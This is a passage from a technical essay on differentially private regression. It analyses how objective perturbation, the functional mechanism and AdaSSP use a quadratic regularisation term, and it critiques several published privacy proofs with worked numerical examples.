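The privacy proof contains an error. To compare how likely the published vector is under two neighbouring datasets, it takes the ratio of the densities of the two noise lengths and cancels the directions because they are uniform. But noise of length r is spread over a sphere whose area is proportional to r^(d−1), and the two datasets imply noise vectors κ and κ′ of slightly different lengths. The true ratio therefore has an extra factor of (‖κ′‖/‖κ‖)^(d−1). With d = 10,000 parameters, a 0.01% difference in length multiplies the ratio by 2.7.

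A simple attack shows that this error matters. The attacker knows that the true model is one of two, a distance Δ apart, and picks the one nearer to the published vector. This guess is wrong only if the noise moves the vector more than Δ/2 towards the other model. For 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the proposed noise has a typical component of only about 0.43Δ in that direction, and the attacker is right 91 per cent of the time. Any algorithm that met this privacy level would limit the attacker to 73 per cent, and with Gaussian noise that meets it, the attacker is right about 55 per cent of the time. The proposed noise is too small to provide the stated privacy, so its gains in accuracy are not evidence that privacy is possible with a smaller loss of accuracy.

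## What does the quadratic term do when the noise is added to the objective?

Objective perturbation adds random noise to the problem instead of to the solution. The analyst draws a random vector b, finds the w that minimises

L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) b·w,

and publishes it. The last term tilts the objective in a random direction, which moves the minimum. In output perturbation the quadratic term limits the sensitivity, and the sensitivity sets the amount of noise. Here the sensitivity plays no part. The privacy proof uses the quadratic term to guarantee that each b leads to exactly one model, and to limit how much one record can change the curvature of the objective.

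### The algorithm

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the method private for losses that depend on w only through the product w·x, as the logistic loss does. They assume that every x has length at most 1 and that the loss, as a function of w·x, has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of at most c. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)).
2. If ε′ is zero or negative, raise λ to c/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) and set ε′ = ε/2.
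3. Draw b with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2).
4. Publish the exact minimiser of the tilted objective.

The average length of b is 2d/ε′, where d is the number of parameters. The first step subtracts an amount from ε to account for the change in curvature, and a larger λ makes this amount smaller.

### How the proof uses the quadratic term

At the minimiser the gradient is zero, so

b = −nλw − Σ ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ).

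An observer who knows the dataset and sees w can therefore work out the only b that could have produced it. The proof also needs the converse, that every b produces exactly one w, and this can fail when λ = 0. If two columns of the data are identical, the objective has no minimiser when b favours one column over the other, because moving weight between them lowers the objective without limit. In logistic regression, each record contributes a gradient of length at most 1, so no w can balance a b longer than n. With the quadratic term, the objective is strongly convex and always has exactly one minimiser.

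This one-to-one map turns the known density of b into a density for w. The density of the published model at w is the density of the matching b times the determinant of

A = nλI + Σ ℓ″ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ℓ″ᵢ is the second derivative of the loss on record i. The determinant measures how large a volume of noise vectors leads to each small volume of models around w. Where the objective curves steeply, many different tilts lead to nearly the same model, so the density there is high.

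Replacing one record changes the noise vector that produces the same w by the difference between two gradients. This difference has length at most 2, so the noise density changes by a factor of at most e^(ε′). The matrix A loses one term of the form ℓ″xxᵀ and gains another, and Chaudhuri and colleagues show that this changes its determinant by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))². The product of these two bounds is e^ε.

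A one-parameter example shows why the determinant matters. Suppose we fit a logistic regression, where c = 1/4, to 1,000 records, and 999 of them have x = 0. At w = 0, A is nλ if the last record also has x = 0, and nλ + 1/4 if it has x = 1. Replacing that record therefore changes the determinant by a factor of 1.25 when nλ = 1 and 26 when nλ = 0.01, and the factor grows without limit as λ falls to zero. Increasing the noise b does not help, because the factor does not depend on the size of b.

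The square in the bound is unnecessary. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, compare the objectives for both datasets with the part they share, which consists of the quadratic term and the other n − 1 records. Adding either version of the last record to this shared part multiplies the determinant by a factor between 1 and 1 + c/(nλ). The two determinants therefore differ by a factor of at most 1 + c/(nλ), which halves the bound on their contribution to ε.

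### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants a logistic regression on 1,000 records with λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. Then nλ = 1, and the determinant costs 2 ln(1.25) = 0.446, more than four times the whole privacy budget. The algorithm therefore raises λ to 0.25/(1000(e^0.025 − 1)), which is about 0.0099, and spends half the budget on the determinant and half on the noise. With ten times as many records, the original λ is just large enough:

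| Records | Cost of the determinant at λ = 0.001 | ε′ left for the noise | λ used | Average slope of the tilt, per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.446 | 0.050 (after raising λ) | 0.0099 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

With Watkins and Arora's single factor, the cost in the first row would be 0.223, and splitting the budget equally would require a λ of only 0.0049.

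The rule for raising λ can produce much more noise when the privacy requirement is slightly weaker. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.45, ε′ is 0.0037. Because this is positive, the algorithm leaves λ unchanged and draws a noise vector of average length 540d. At ε = 0.44, it raises λ to 0.0021, and the average length is only 9d. The analyst can avoid this jump by choosing a larger λ from the start.

Losses with sharp bends need a stronger quadratic term. Chaudhuri and colleagues use a Huber loss as one smooth substitute for the hinge loss. It rounds the corner over a width set by h and has c = 1/(2h), so c is 5 when h = 0.1. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the algorithm then needs λ of about 0.2, which pulls the model strongly towards zero. A larger h needs a smaller λ but approximates the hinge loss less closely.

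### When it is more accurate than adding noise to the solution

If the loss is linear in w, objective perturbation and output perturbation are the same. The linear noise term moves the minimiser by exactly −b/(nλ), which has the same distribution as the noise in output perturbation for the same ε. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, use this case to show the least noise that objective perturbation could need.

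Objective and output perturbation differ once the data give the loss some curvature. Suppose the average loss is close to quadratic near its minimum and has curvature h in some direction. The tilt then moves the model by b/(n(h + λ)) in that direction, whereas output perturbation still moves it by b/(nλ). With h = 0.09 and λ = 0.01, the tilt moves the model a tenth as far and increases the loss by a hundredth as much. Even if the determinant takes half of the privacy budget, which doubles the length of b, the increase in loss is a twenty-fifth of that from output perturbation. Objective perturbation moves the model mainly in directions where changing it has little effect on the average loss over the data.

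The general bound follows from the gradient. At the published model, the regularised objective without the tilt has a gradient of length ‖b‖/n, so by strong convexity its value is within ‖b‖²/(2n²λ) of the minimum. If the best model has length at most R, the expected excess training loss is at most

λR²/2 + 2d(d + 1)/(λn²ε′²).

With n = 1,000,000 records, d = 100 parameters, ε = 1 and R = 1, the best λ and the resulting bound for objective perturbation are both 0.0002. For output perturbation with logistic loss, the bound is 0.002, at λ = 0.0027. The bound for objective perturbation is of order d/(nε), which matches the lower bound that Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 for every ε-differentially private algorithm.

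The model's generalisation gap is at most 2/(λn), because the added noise does not depend on the records and so cancels in the stability proof. In the example, the total bound is 0.00201, compared with 0.0020 for regularised ERM without privacy and 0.0027 for output perturbation. The best λ is 0.002, the same as without privacy.

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare output and objective perturbation by the number of records they need. When privacy is the main constraint, halving the allowed excess risk takes about 2.8 times as many records with output perturbation and twice as many with objective perturbation. The number also grows with the square of the length of the best model's coefficient vector for output perturbation, but only in proportion to that length for objective perturbation. Objective perturbation therefore has the largest advantage on hard problems, which tend to need long coefficient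 vectors.

Output perturbation can still be the better choice, because it works for losses with corners and for losses that do not depend on a single product w·x. It can also be more accurate if the data have very little curvature compared with λ, since objective perturbation may then use up to half its privacy budget on the determinant for little gain. A large c has a similar effect, because it raises the smallest λ that objective perturbation allows.

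### Gaussian noise, constraints and the lasso

*Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) extended objective perturbation to (ε, δ)-differential privacy by drawing b from a Gaussian distribution. The method requires λ to be at least 2c/(εn). For a loss with slope at most 1, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation √(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 parameters, b has length about 1,000, compared with 20,000 for the earlier kind of noise. The bound on the excess training loss improves by the same factor, of order √d.

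Kifer and colleagues also extended the method to constrained problems and to regularisers with corners, such as the lasso penalty. The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero with positive probability, so the published model has no density and the change of variables fails. They replace the penalty with a sequence of smooth approximations. Each approximation gives a private algorithm, and for every dataset and every b the solutions converge to the lasso solution. They prove that this kind of convergence preserves privacy in the limit, even though the output distributions may look quite different. They treat constraints similarly, with penalties that grow steeper outside the allowed region.

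The quadratic term remains in the objective throughout. The lasso penalty cannot replace it, because it lacks the curvature that limits the determinant.

Redberg and colleagues reduced the noise with a more exact calculation. Like Kifer and colleagues, they count datasets as neighbouring if one has a record that the other lacks. For logistic regression with 1,000 records and λ = 0.005, their analysis allows a standard deviation of about 4.1 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, while the 2012 formula gives 10.1. With a linear loss, objective perturbation just adds Gaussian noise, which needs a standard deviation of at least 3.7. An analysis that covers the whole class of losses could therefore reduce the noise by at most about another 10 per cent.

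They also found an oversight in the earlier proofs for Gaussian noise. The privacy loss contains the product b·g, where g is the change in gradient when one record changes. If g were a fixed vector of length 1, this product would typically be about as large as one standard deviation of the noise, however many parameters the model has. But g depends on the published model, which depends on b, so in principle g could point in nearly the same direction as b. With 10,000 parameters and a standard deviation of 4.1, the corresponding term in the privacy loss could then be about 24 instead of 0.24.

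Losses that depend on w only through w·x avoid the problem. Their gradient points along x for every w, so only the component of b along x matters. For other losses, the bound depends on the number of parameters. The problem does not affect the original ε-differential privacy proof, because that proof already covers the worst direction.

### Publishing an approximate minimiser

The proof solves for the noise b from the published model, using the condition that the gradient is zero. Most software stops before the gradient reaches zero, so the guarantee does not apply to the model it returns.

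In 2019, *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, by Iyengar, Near and colleagues, proposed approximate minima perturbation as a remedy. The analyst runs any solver on the tilted objective until the gradient has length at most γ, then adds a second, much smaller Gaussian vector to the result. The quadratic term keeps the solver's answer within γ/λ of the exact minimiser, which is already private, so the second vector only has to hide an error of that size. The analyst divides ε and δ between the two noise vectors.

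The formula for the second vector uses a sensitivity of γ/λ, but the errors on two neighbouring datasets can add up, so the safe value is 2γ/λ. Even the doubled noise can be small. With λ = 0.005, γ = 10⁻⁷, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a share of 0.01 of ε for this step, its standard deviation is 0.025 per coefficient. By comparison, for 1,000 records and a total ε of 1, the tilt moves a coefficient by about 0.06 in the directions where logistic loss curves most, and by up to 2.8 where the loss is flat.

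Iyengar and colleagues also extended the method to convex losses that do not depend on a single product w·x. The smallest allowed λ is then proportional to the rank of the loss's Hessian, which is at most the number of parameters. A loss with 10,000 parameters and a full-rank Hessian needs a λ 5,000 times larger than logistic regression does. Iyengar and colleagues' formula for b does not account for the dependence that Redberg and colleagues identified, so the proof does not establish the stated privacy guarantee for these losses.

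Redberg and colleagues still require the loss to depend on w only through w·x, but they don't assume that its slope is bounded. Their algorithm modifies any smooth loss of this form so that its gradients stay within a chosen limit. They prove that it needs on the order of n log n gradient computations. In the 2014 analysis, noisy gradient descent, which adds noise at every step, needs about n² steps to reach the best possible accuracy.

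Watkins and Arora removed the second noise vector. They run ordinary gradient descent on the tilted objective for a fixed number of steps N and publish the last point. Their proof uses the map from b to the N-th point instead of the map from b to the exact minimiser. The map to the N-th point need not be one-to-one after only a few steps, because the curvature changes along the path. The quadratic term shrinks the distance to the minimiser by a constant factor at each step, so after enough steps the map is close to the exact one and can be inverted. The extra privacy loss from stopping early falls geometrically with N.

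They work through a logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters and λ = 0.01. Their main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps, and 1,500 steps give ε = 1 with δ below 10⁻⁷. A more detailed calculation reduces the requirement to 519 steps. The bound on the expected excess loss is 0.059, of which the noise contributes 0.0001. For comparison, a model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.69. When λ is small, the required number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so a λ ten times smaller would need about ten times as many steps.

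The starting point has to be fixed in advance. Suppose the model has one parameter, λ = 1, the average record is m, the loss is zw and the tilt has slope t. If the analyst starts at w = t, a single step of size ½ gives

t − ½(t + m + t) = −m/2.

The noise cancels completely, and anyone can read off the exact average. Starting at zero, or at any other public point, avoids this.

### A random quadratic term

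All these versions need losses with bounded slope or an algorithm that clips the gradients. For squared loss, the bound and therefore the noise grow with the limit on the length of w. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, make the quadratic term itself random. They choose a public point w₀ and minimise

Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + a·(w − w₀) + (s/2)(w − w₀)ᵀW(w − w₀),

where a is a Gaussian vector, s is a positive number and W is a random matrix. They suggest W = GGᵀ, where G is a table of independent standard normal numbers with more columns than rows. Such a matrix curves upward in every direction, by a random amount.

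Replacing a record changes the gradient at w₀, and the vector a hides this change in the usual way. Away from w₀ the gradient can change by more, but for a smooth loss the extra change is at most proportional to the distance from w₀. The gradient of the quadratic term is also proportional to that distance, so a small change in W, of size at most 2c/s, is enough to produce the same model from the neighbouring dataset, however far the model is from w₀. If s is large enough, this change alters the density of W only slightly. In the proof, δ accounts for the rare cases in which W has almost no curvature in some direction.

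Random curvature provides privacy as well as a unique minimiser. This requires a convex, smooth loss whose Hessian has bounded rank. The gradients at w₀ on any two possible records must also differ by a bounded amount, which holds for squared loss with w₀ = 0 if x and y are bounded. When the solution is only approximate, Cortild and Cartis add a small Gaussian vector to it, as Iyengar and colleagues do.

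They compared the method with ordinary objective perturbation on a least-squares problem with a lasso penalty, using synthetic data with either 300 records and 70 parameters or 400 records and 100 parameters. They restricted each coefficient to between −κ and κ and varied κ. The ordinary method's training loss rose with κ because its noise depends on the largest possible gradient, while the new method's loss stayed flat. With 300 records and ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the new method's loss over ten runs averaged 0.00007, compared with 96 for a version of the ordinary method that clips gradients at length 10,000.

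The curve is flat because the curvature of the random term far exceeds that of the data. In this setting the paper's formulas require s to be about 170,000, which gives the random term an average curvature of about 24 million in each direction, while the data contribute curvature on the order of a thousand. The published coefficient vector therefore has a length of only about 0.001, so the model predicts almost zero for every record. Always publishing the public point 0 would give practically the same curve with perfect privacy.

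The ordinary method also does badly here. Even with κ = 1, its noise pushes most coefficients to one end of their allowed range or the other. The noise has a standard deviation of about 390,000 per coordinate, while the quadratic term has a strength of only 7,000, about 3,500 times weaker than the random one.

The experiment confirms that linear noise grows with the allowed range, but neither method learned much from the data. The curvature of the data grows in proportion to the number of records, while the required s does not depend on that number. On this problem, the data would match the random term only with around ten million records.

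## Why is the quadratic term only a heuristic in the functional mechanism?

Objective perturbation adds noise only to a linear term of the objective, and its privacy proof relies on the quadratic term to control the rest. The functional mechanism adds noise to every coefficient. This makes the whole noisy objective private, so an analyst could publish it in full, and its minimiser is private by post-processing. The mechanism adds the quadratic term only afterwards, because the noise can produce an objective that has no minimum.

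### The mechanism

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*, designed the method for objectives that are polynomials in the parameters. For linear regression with d predictors, the total squared loss is

Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² = Σᵢyᵢ² − 2Σⱼ(Σᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ)wⱼ + Σⱼₗ(Σᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₗ)wⱼwₗ.

The data enter only through the coefficients, which are sums over the records. Every x has length at most 1 and every y lies between −1 and 1. The mechanism has three steps:

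1. Compute the coefficients.
2. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2(d + 1)²/ε to each one.
3. Publish the w that minimises the noisy polynomial.

Laplace noise of scale b has density proportional to exp(−|t|/b) and standard deviation √2·b. The scale here depends on how much one record can contribute to the coefficients. A record adds y² to the constant, −2yxⱼ to each linear coefficient and xⱼxₗ to each quadratic one. Each xⱼ and y is at most 1 in absolute value, so the absolute values of these contributions sum to at most 1 + 2d + d² = (d + 1)². Replacing a record removes one set of contributions and adds another, so the coefficients change by at most 2(d + 1)² in total. The density of each noisy coefficient changes by a factor of at most exp(change/b), and the product of these factors is at most e^ε.

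The functional mechanism's privacy proof does not involve the minimiser, so it needs only a limit on the size of each record's contribution. It does not depend on convexity, a Lipschitz constant or the regularisation strength λ. In output perturbation, by contrast, the amount of noise depends on λ.

### An objective with no minimum

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with one predictor and three records (x, y): (1, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.5, −1). The objective is

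2.06w² − 2.34w + 1.25,

which is smallest at w = 0.57. With ε = 1, the noise on each coefficient has scale 8 and a standard deviation of 11.3, more than five times the leading coefficient. The noisy leading coefficient is negative with probability ½exp(−2.06/8), or about 0.39.

Suppose the noise is −5 on that coefficient and zero on the others. The objective becomes −2.94w² − 2.34w + 1.25, which falls without limit in both directions. Software that solves for zero slope would return w = −0.40, which is the curve's maximum and has the wrong sign.

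With several predictors, the quadratic coefficients form the matrix M = XᵀX. With the noisy version M*, the objective has a unique minimum only if all eigenvalues of M* are positive. If any eigenvalue is negative, the objective falls without limit along some direction.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to rerun the mechanism until the noisy objective has a minimum, but this weakens the privacy guarantee from ε to 2ε. The probability of ending with a particular polynomial is its probability in one attempt divided by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Replacing a record can change each of these by a factor of e^ε in opposite directions, so their ratio can change by a factor of e^(2ε). To keep the total at ε = 1, each attempt must use ε = 0.5. In the example, this doubles the noise scale to 16 and raises each attempt's chance of failure to 0.44.

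The second repair adds a quadratic term. Zhang and colleagues add a positive constant to every diagonal entry of M*, as ridge regression does, and call this a "heuristic approach". Because the loss is a sum over records, this constant is Hoerl and Kennard's k, which equals nλ/2 when the loss is an average. Based on their experiments, they recommend setting it to four times the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, k is about 45, and the chance of a negative leading coefficient falls from 0.39 to about 0.001.

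The rule is less effective with more predictors. If the entries of a symmetric d × d noise matrix have standard deviation σ, its smallest eigenvalue is typically about −2σ√d. A k of 4σ can offset this by itself only up to about four predictors. With 13 predictors the smallest eigenvalue is about −7.2σ, so the data term must offset the rest.

The third repair, spectral trimming, handles the remaining cases. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of M* + kI, deletes those that are zero or negative, and minimises the objective over the remaining directions. Many vectors w match the solution in those directions, and the shortest has no component in the deleted ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a non-positive eigenvalue is mostly noise, so deleting it loses little information.

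Trimming alone would not be enough, because it keeps tiny positive eigenvalues. In the example without k, the noisy leading coefficient falls between 0 and 0.5 about one time in 40. When it does, the published w is more likely than not to exceed 5 in absolute value, almost ten times the right answer.

Neither k nor trimming affects privacy. The rule for k uses only d and ε, and trimming uses only the noisy matrix, so both are post-processing. An analyst could skip them, or choose a different k after looking at M*, without weakening the guarantee. Choosing k by looking at the original M would break the guarantee.

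### The accuracy theorem does not use the repairs

The paper's only theorem about how close the published model comes to the best one covers the mechanism without repairs. Under this theorem, the output approaches the minimiser of the expected loss as the number of records n goes to infinity. The proof divides the noisy objective by n, which doesn't change its minimiser. As n grows, the averaged coefficients converge to their expected values and the noise, divided by n, goes to zero.

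The theorem gives no rate, and it needs an assumption that the paper leaves out, namely that the expected loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose two predictors are always identical, so that M has a zero eigenvalue in one direction for every n. The noise in that direction is as likely to be negative as positive, so without repairs the noisy objective has no minimum at least half the time, even with a billion records. Adding k = 4σ would fix nearly all of these cases, because the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only about 1.2σ. The quadratic term is essential here, although the paper has no theorem that shows this.

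### What the constant costs

The constant k makes a minimum likely, but it also pulls the solution towards zero. In the example, adding k reduces the noise-free solution from 1.17/2.06 = 0.57 to 1.17/47.3 = 0.025. The noise on the linear coefficient then moves the solution by about 0.12, so the analyst publishes mostly noise.

The damage shrinks as the dataset grows, because M grows in proportion to n and k does not. The table uses many copies of the three records, with ε = 1 and k = 45.

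| Records | Chance of no minimum without k | Solution with k, before noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the solution with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 30,000 | practically zero | 0.567 | 0.0004 |

The rule helps when data are scarce but adds unnecessary bias when they are not. With 300 records, a minimum is practically certain even without k, and the solution would then have noise of about 0.04 and almost no bias. Setting k to 45 introduces a bias of 0.10 to prevent a failure that almost certainly would not happen. With 30,000 records, the bias of 0.0012 hardly matters, though it is still three times the noise. This ratio stays the same for larger datasets because bias and noise both shrink in proportion to 1/n.

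For averaged losses, the same k corresponds to a regularisation strength of λ = 30 with three records and λ = 0.003 with 30,000.

### Does the noise shrink with more data?

Wu and colleagues describe the noise scale as a major weakness of the functional mechanism. They write that, for strongly convex objectives, output perturbation needs noise of order 1/n, which vanishes as the dataset grows, while the functional mechanism's noise does not depend on n. Zhang and colleagues had listed this independence from n among their method's strengths.

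The statement about scale is correct, but output perturbation adds noise to the model, while the functional mechanism adds it to coefficients that are sums over n records. Dividing the noisy objective by n does not move its minimiser and turns the noise scale into 2(d + 1)²/(nε), so the functional mechanism's noise also shrinks like 1/n relative to the data. In the example with 30,000 records, the noise moves the solution by about 0.0004. With 300,000 records, it would move it a tenth as far.

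The functional mechanism is more accurate than output perturbation on this problem. Suppose an analyst applies output perturbation to the 30,000 records with ε = 1 and allows w between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz constant is 4, so the sensitivity bound is 8/(λn). Raising λ reduces the noise but increases the bias. Noise and bias are equal, at about 0.012 each, when λ is about 0.03, and the typical error is then about 0.017. The functional mechanism's typical error is 0.0013 with k and 0.0004 without it. Even with the best λ for each n, output perturbation's error falls only like 1/√n on this problem.

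Output perturbation has to be private for every possible dataset, including one where all the measurements are zero and only λ supplies curvature, so it cannot exploit how well these records determine w. The functional mechanism can, because it adds noise to the curvature and then uses whatever curvature remains.

This advantage depends on having few predictors and no weak directions. With 13 predictors and ε = 1, the noise on each entry of M has a standard deviation of 2√2·14², or about 554, so the smallest eigenvalue of the noise matrix is about −4,000. In the best case, the records have length 1 and spread evenly over all directions, which makes every eigenvalue of M equal to n/13. The data then outweigh the noise only above about 52,000 records. Real predictors are usually correlated, which lowers the smallest eigenvalue of M and raises the number of records needed.

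### A tighter noise scale

Much of that requirement comes from a loose count. The bound (d + 1)² allows every entry of x to be as large as 1, but x has length at most 1, so its entries cannot all be large at once. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ √d·‖x‖ ≤ √d.

The linear coefficients from one record therefore add up to at most 2√d in absolute value instead of 2d. The quadratic ones add up to Σⱼₗ|xⱼxₗ| = (Σⱼ|xⱼ|)², which is at most d instead of d². One record contributes at most 1 + 2√d + d = (1 + √d)², so a noise scale of

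2(1 + √d)²/ε

is enough for the same privacy guarantee. The two scales agree for one predictor. For 13 predictors the scale falls from 392/ε to 42/ε, and the 52,000 records in the calculation above become about 5,600. For 100 predictors the scale is 84 times smaller. A record whose entries all equal 1/√d and whose y is 1 reaches the limit of (1 + √d)², so this way of counting allows no further gain. Leaving out the constant, which never affects the minimiser, saves a little more and lowers the scale to 2(2√d + d)/ε.

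The rule sets k to a multiple of the noise, so the tighter scale also reduces k, from about 2,200 to 240 with 13 predictors and ε = 1. The loose count in the published formula therefore adds unnecessary bias as well as noise.

### Logistic regression

The logistic loss is not a polynomial, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the first three terms of its Taylor series. With z = w·x, they use

ln(1 + e^z) ≈ ln 2 + z/2 + z²/8.

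"Functional Mechanism: Regression Analysis under Differential Privacy" bounds the error from the quadratic approximation at about 0.015 per record. The bound holds only if z = w·x lies between −1 and 1, and nothing in the mechanism enforces that. At z = 5, log(1 + e^z) is about 5.0, but the approximation gives 6.3. In the paper's example, with records (x, y) of (−0.5, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the approximate objective has its minimum at w = 0.80 and the true one at about 0.84. More data do not close such a gap, so the limit theorem does not carry over to logistic regression.

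For logistic regression with d predictors, the noise scale is (d²/4 + 3d)/ε. It falls to (√d + d/4)/ε if we apply the Cauchy–Schwarz argument again and combine the two parts of each linear coefficient before taking absolute values. Combining them helps because one record contributes (½ − y)xⱼ, and |½ − y| is always ½. With 13 predictors, the scale drops from 81/ε to 6.9/ε.

The loss in ordinary logistic regression is convex, and objective perturbation applies to it directly. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say that the loss is not convex and that objective perturbation therefore cannot handle it, and they use this claim as part of their case for the new mechanism.

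### AdaSSP: the same term with an accuracy theorem

For linear regression, the functional mechanism amounts to releasing noisy versions of XᵀX and Xᵀy. Statisticians call these sufficient statistics because the least-squares solution depends on the data only through them. Other researchers had already proposed adding noise to them directly and solving for the coefficients, a method known as sufficient statistics perturbation. It has the same weakness, because if XᵀX has a small eigenvalue, the noisy matrix can be nearly singular and have a very large inverse.

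Wang (2018), in *Revisiting differentially private linear regression*, repaired the method with AdaSSP, an algorithm that gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy and splits the privacy budget into three equal parts. Suppose every x has length at most 1, and let s = 3√ln(6/δ)/ε.

1. Release a private lower estimate of the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX. This is the true value plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, minus a safety margin of 3 ln(6/δ)/ε, and never less than zero.
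2. Set k = s√(d ln(2d²/η)) minus this estimate, or zero if the result is negative. Here η is the probability with which the accuracy guarantee may fail.
3. Release XᵀX and Xᵀy with Gaussian noise, of standard deviation s per entry when |y| is at most 1.
4. Publish the solution of (noisy XᵀX + kI)w = noisy Xᵀy.

Choosing k uses privacy budget only in the first step. Everything after the three releases is post-processing, as in the functional mechanism. The two methods differ in the accuracy theorem, whose proof uses k.

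To see how, write A for XᵀX, E for the noise on it, e for the noise on Xᵀy and w° for the least-squares solution. Multiplying out the definitions gives

published w − w° = (A + kI + E)⁻¹(e − Ew° − kw°).

The size of the last bracket is known in advance, up to the length of w°, but the noise can make the inverse very large. Wang's proof therefore requires the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector to be at most half the sum of k and the smallest eigenvalue of A. The noise can then at most double the size of the inverse. If k is zero and A has an eigenvalue near zero, this condition fails and the proof gives no bound on the error.

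Once the condition holds, the excess of the total squared loss is at most of order

ds²‖w°‖²/(k + λ_min) + k‖w°‖²,

up to logarithmic factors, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of A. The first term comes from the noise and the second from the pull towards zero. When λ_min is close to zero, they balance at a k of about s√d, and the excess loss is of order s√d‖w°‖². When λ_min is much larger than s√d, the best k is zero and the excess loss is of order ds²‖w°‖²/λ_min. AdaSSP's rule switches between the two cases by itself. In both, the result matches the lower bounds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy that follow from the work of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, again up to logarithmic factors.

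The length of w° multiplies both terms, so the choice of k does not depend on it. This is useful because an algorithm cannot release that length privately without further assumptions. The cancellation works only if the largest possible outcome is not much larger than the length of w°, which is the largest prediction w° can give for a record of length at most 1. Wang leaves the general case open.

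The published k is slightly too small for the proof as written. With 13 predictors, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, s is about 11.9 and the target for k + λ_min is about 127. The noise matrix can stretch a vector by about 2s√d, or 85, which is two-thirds of the target rather than the half used in the proof. The argument still holds as long as the stretch is smaller than the target, so only the constant changes. For the same noise, the functional mechanism's rule of four standard deviations would give about 47, less than the 85 that may be necessary.

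AdaSSP's rule also avoids the bias that the functional mechanism keeps for large datasets. For the three-record example with the same ε, δ and η, it gives a k of about 23. For the 30,000 records, the private estimate of the eigenvalue is around 20,550, far above the target, so k is zero. The typical error is about 0.0007, compared with 0.0013 for the functional mechanism with its fixed k. The two privacy guarantees differ because AdaSSP allows a small δ and counts datasets as neighbouring if one has a record that the other lacks.

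The functional mechanism can fail badly without the quadratic term. In Wang's tests on a small car dataset at ε = 0.1, the mean squared error was about 1,700 without the term and 0.13 with it, though a trivial model also scored 0.13.

Wang's argument does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. A similar theorem could be proved for the functional mechanism if k grows at least as fast as the spectral norm of its Laplace noise matrix. The quadratic term is a heuristic there because the original paper does not connect its size to such a condition, and the chosen multiple of four would not meet it for more than a few predictors.

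### Later versions of the functional mechanism

*Differentially Private Log-Location-Scale Regression Using Functional Mechanism* (Sheng and Fang, 2024) extends the method to models that predict how long a machine will run before it fails. The paper expands the log-likelihood to second order and adds noise to its coefficients. For one of the two models, it bounds the coefficients' sensitivity by 4 + 4√d + d = (2 + √d)², using the length of x as the tighter scale above does. With 35 predictors the bound is about 63, whereas counting every entry as 1 would give 1,369.

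They scale each predictor by its smallest and largest values in the dataset, which weakens their results. Changing one extreme record can change the scaled values of every other record, and the sensitivity bound does not cover this. Using fixed public limits, as Zhang and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

Their algorithm also has none of the three repairs, and the noise seems too large for it to work without them. In one simulation, with 20 predictors, 4,000 training records and ε = 0.5, each noisy coefficient has a standard deviation of about 59. After scaling, the data contribute a curvature of only about 1 in most directions, so the noisy objective would almost never have a maximum. Yet the paper reports a median prediction error of about 0.45, the same as without privacy, which the algorithm as written does not explain.

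Other researchers applied the idea to neural networks. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes a private auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs. Its designers replace the layers' loss functions with truncated Taylor polynomials and add noise to the coefficients.

### Less noise instead of more regularisation

With less noise, the noisy matrix needs a smaller k. Several recent methods for linear regression reduce the noise by arranging the statistics so that one record can change them less. They treat two datasets as neighbouring if one has an extra record, and they assume that every predictor and outcome lies between 0 and 1.

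*Refined Differentially Private Linear Regression via Extension of a Free Lunch Result* (2026) covers regression with one predictor. One record contributes xy, (1 − x)y and 1 − y to three sums. These contributions are never negative and add up to 1, so the three sums together have a sensitivity of 1. The method can add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε′ to each sum, where ε′ is the share of the privacy budget allocated to the group. It allocates half of ε to this group and half to a second group built in the same way.

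S and Tandon (2026), in *PROBES*, extend this to several predictors and a single release. For each predictor they use the three functions (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x², which also add up to 1. Multiplying one function per predictor by either y or 1 − y gives 2·3^p products for p predictors. These products add up to 1 for every record, so the full table of sums has sensitivity 1 and needs noise of scale 1/ε. The analyst recovers the entries of XᵀX and Xᵀy as weighted sums of cells. For example, the sum of x is the sum of x² plus half the sum of 2x(1 − x).

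Adding up many noisy cells also adds up their noise. The standard deviation of the noise in one predictor's sum of squares, at ε = 1, shows the trade-off against releasing all the statistics directly with a single joint noise scale:

| Predictors | Direct release | PROBES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 | 10 |
| 8 | 76 | 94 |

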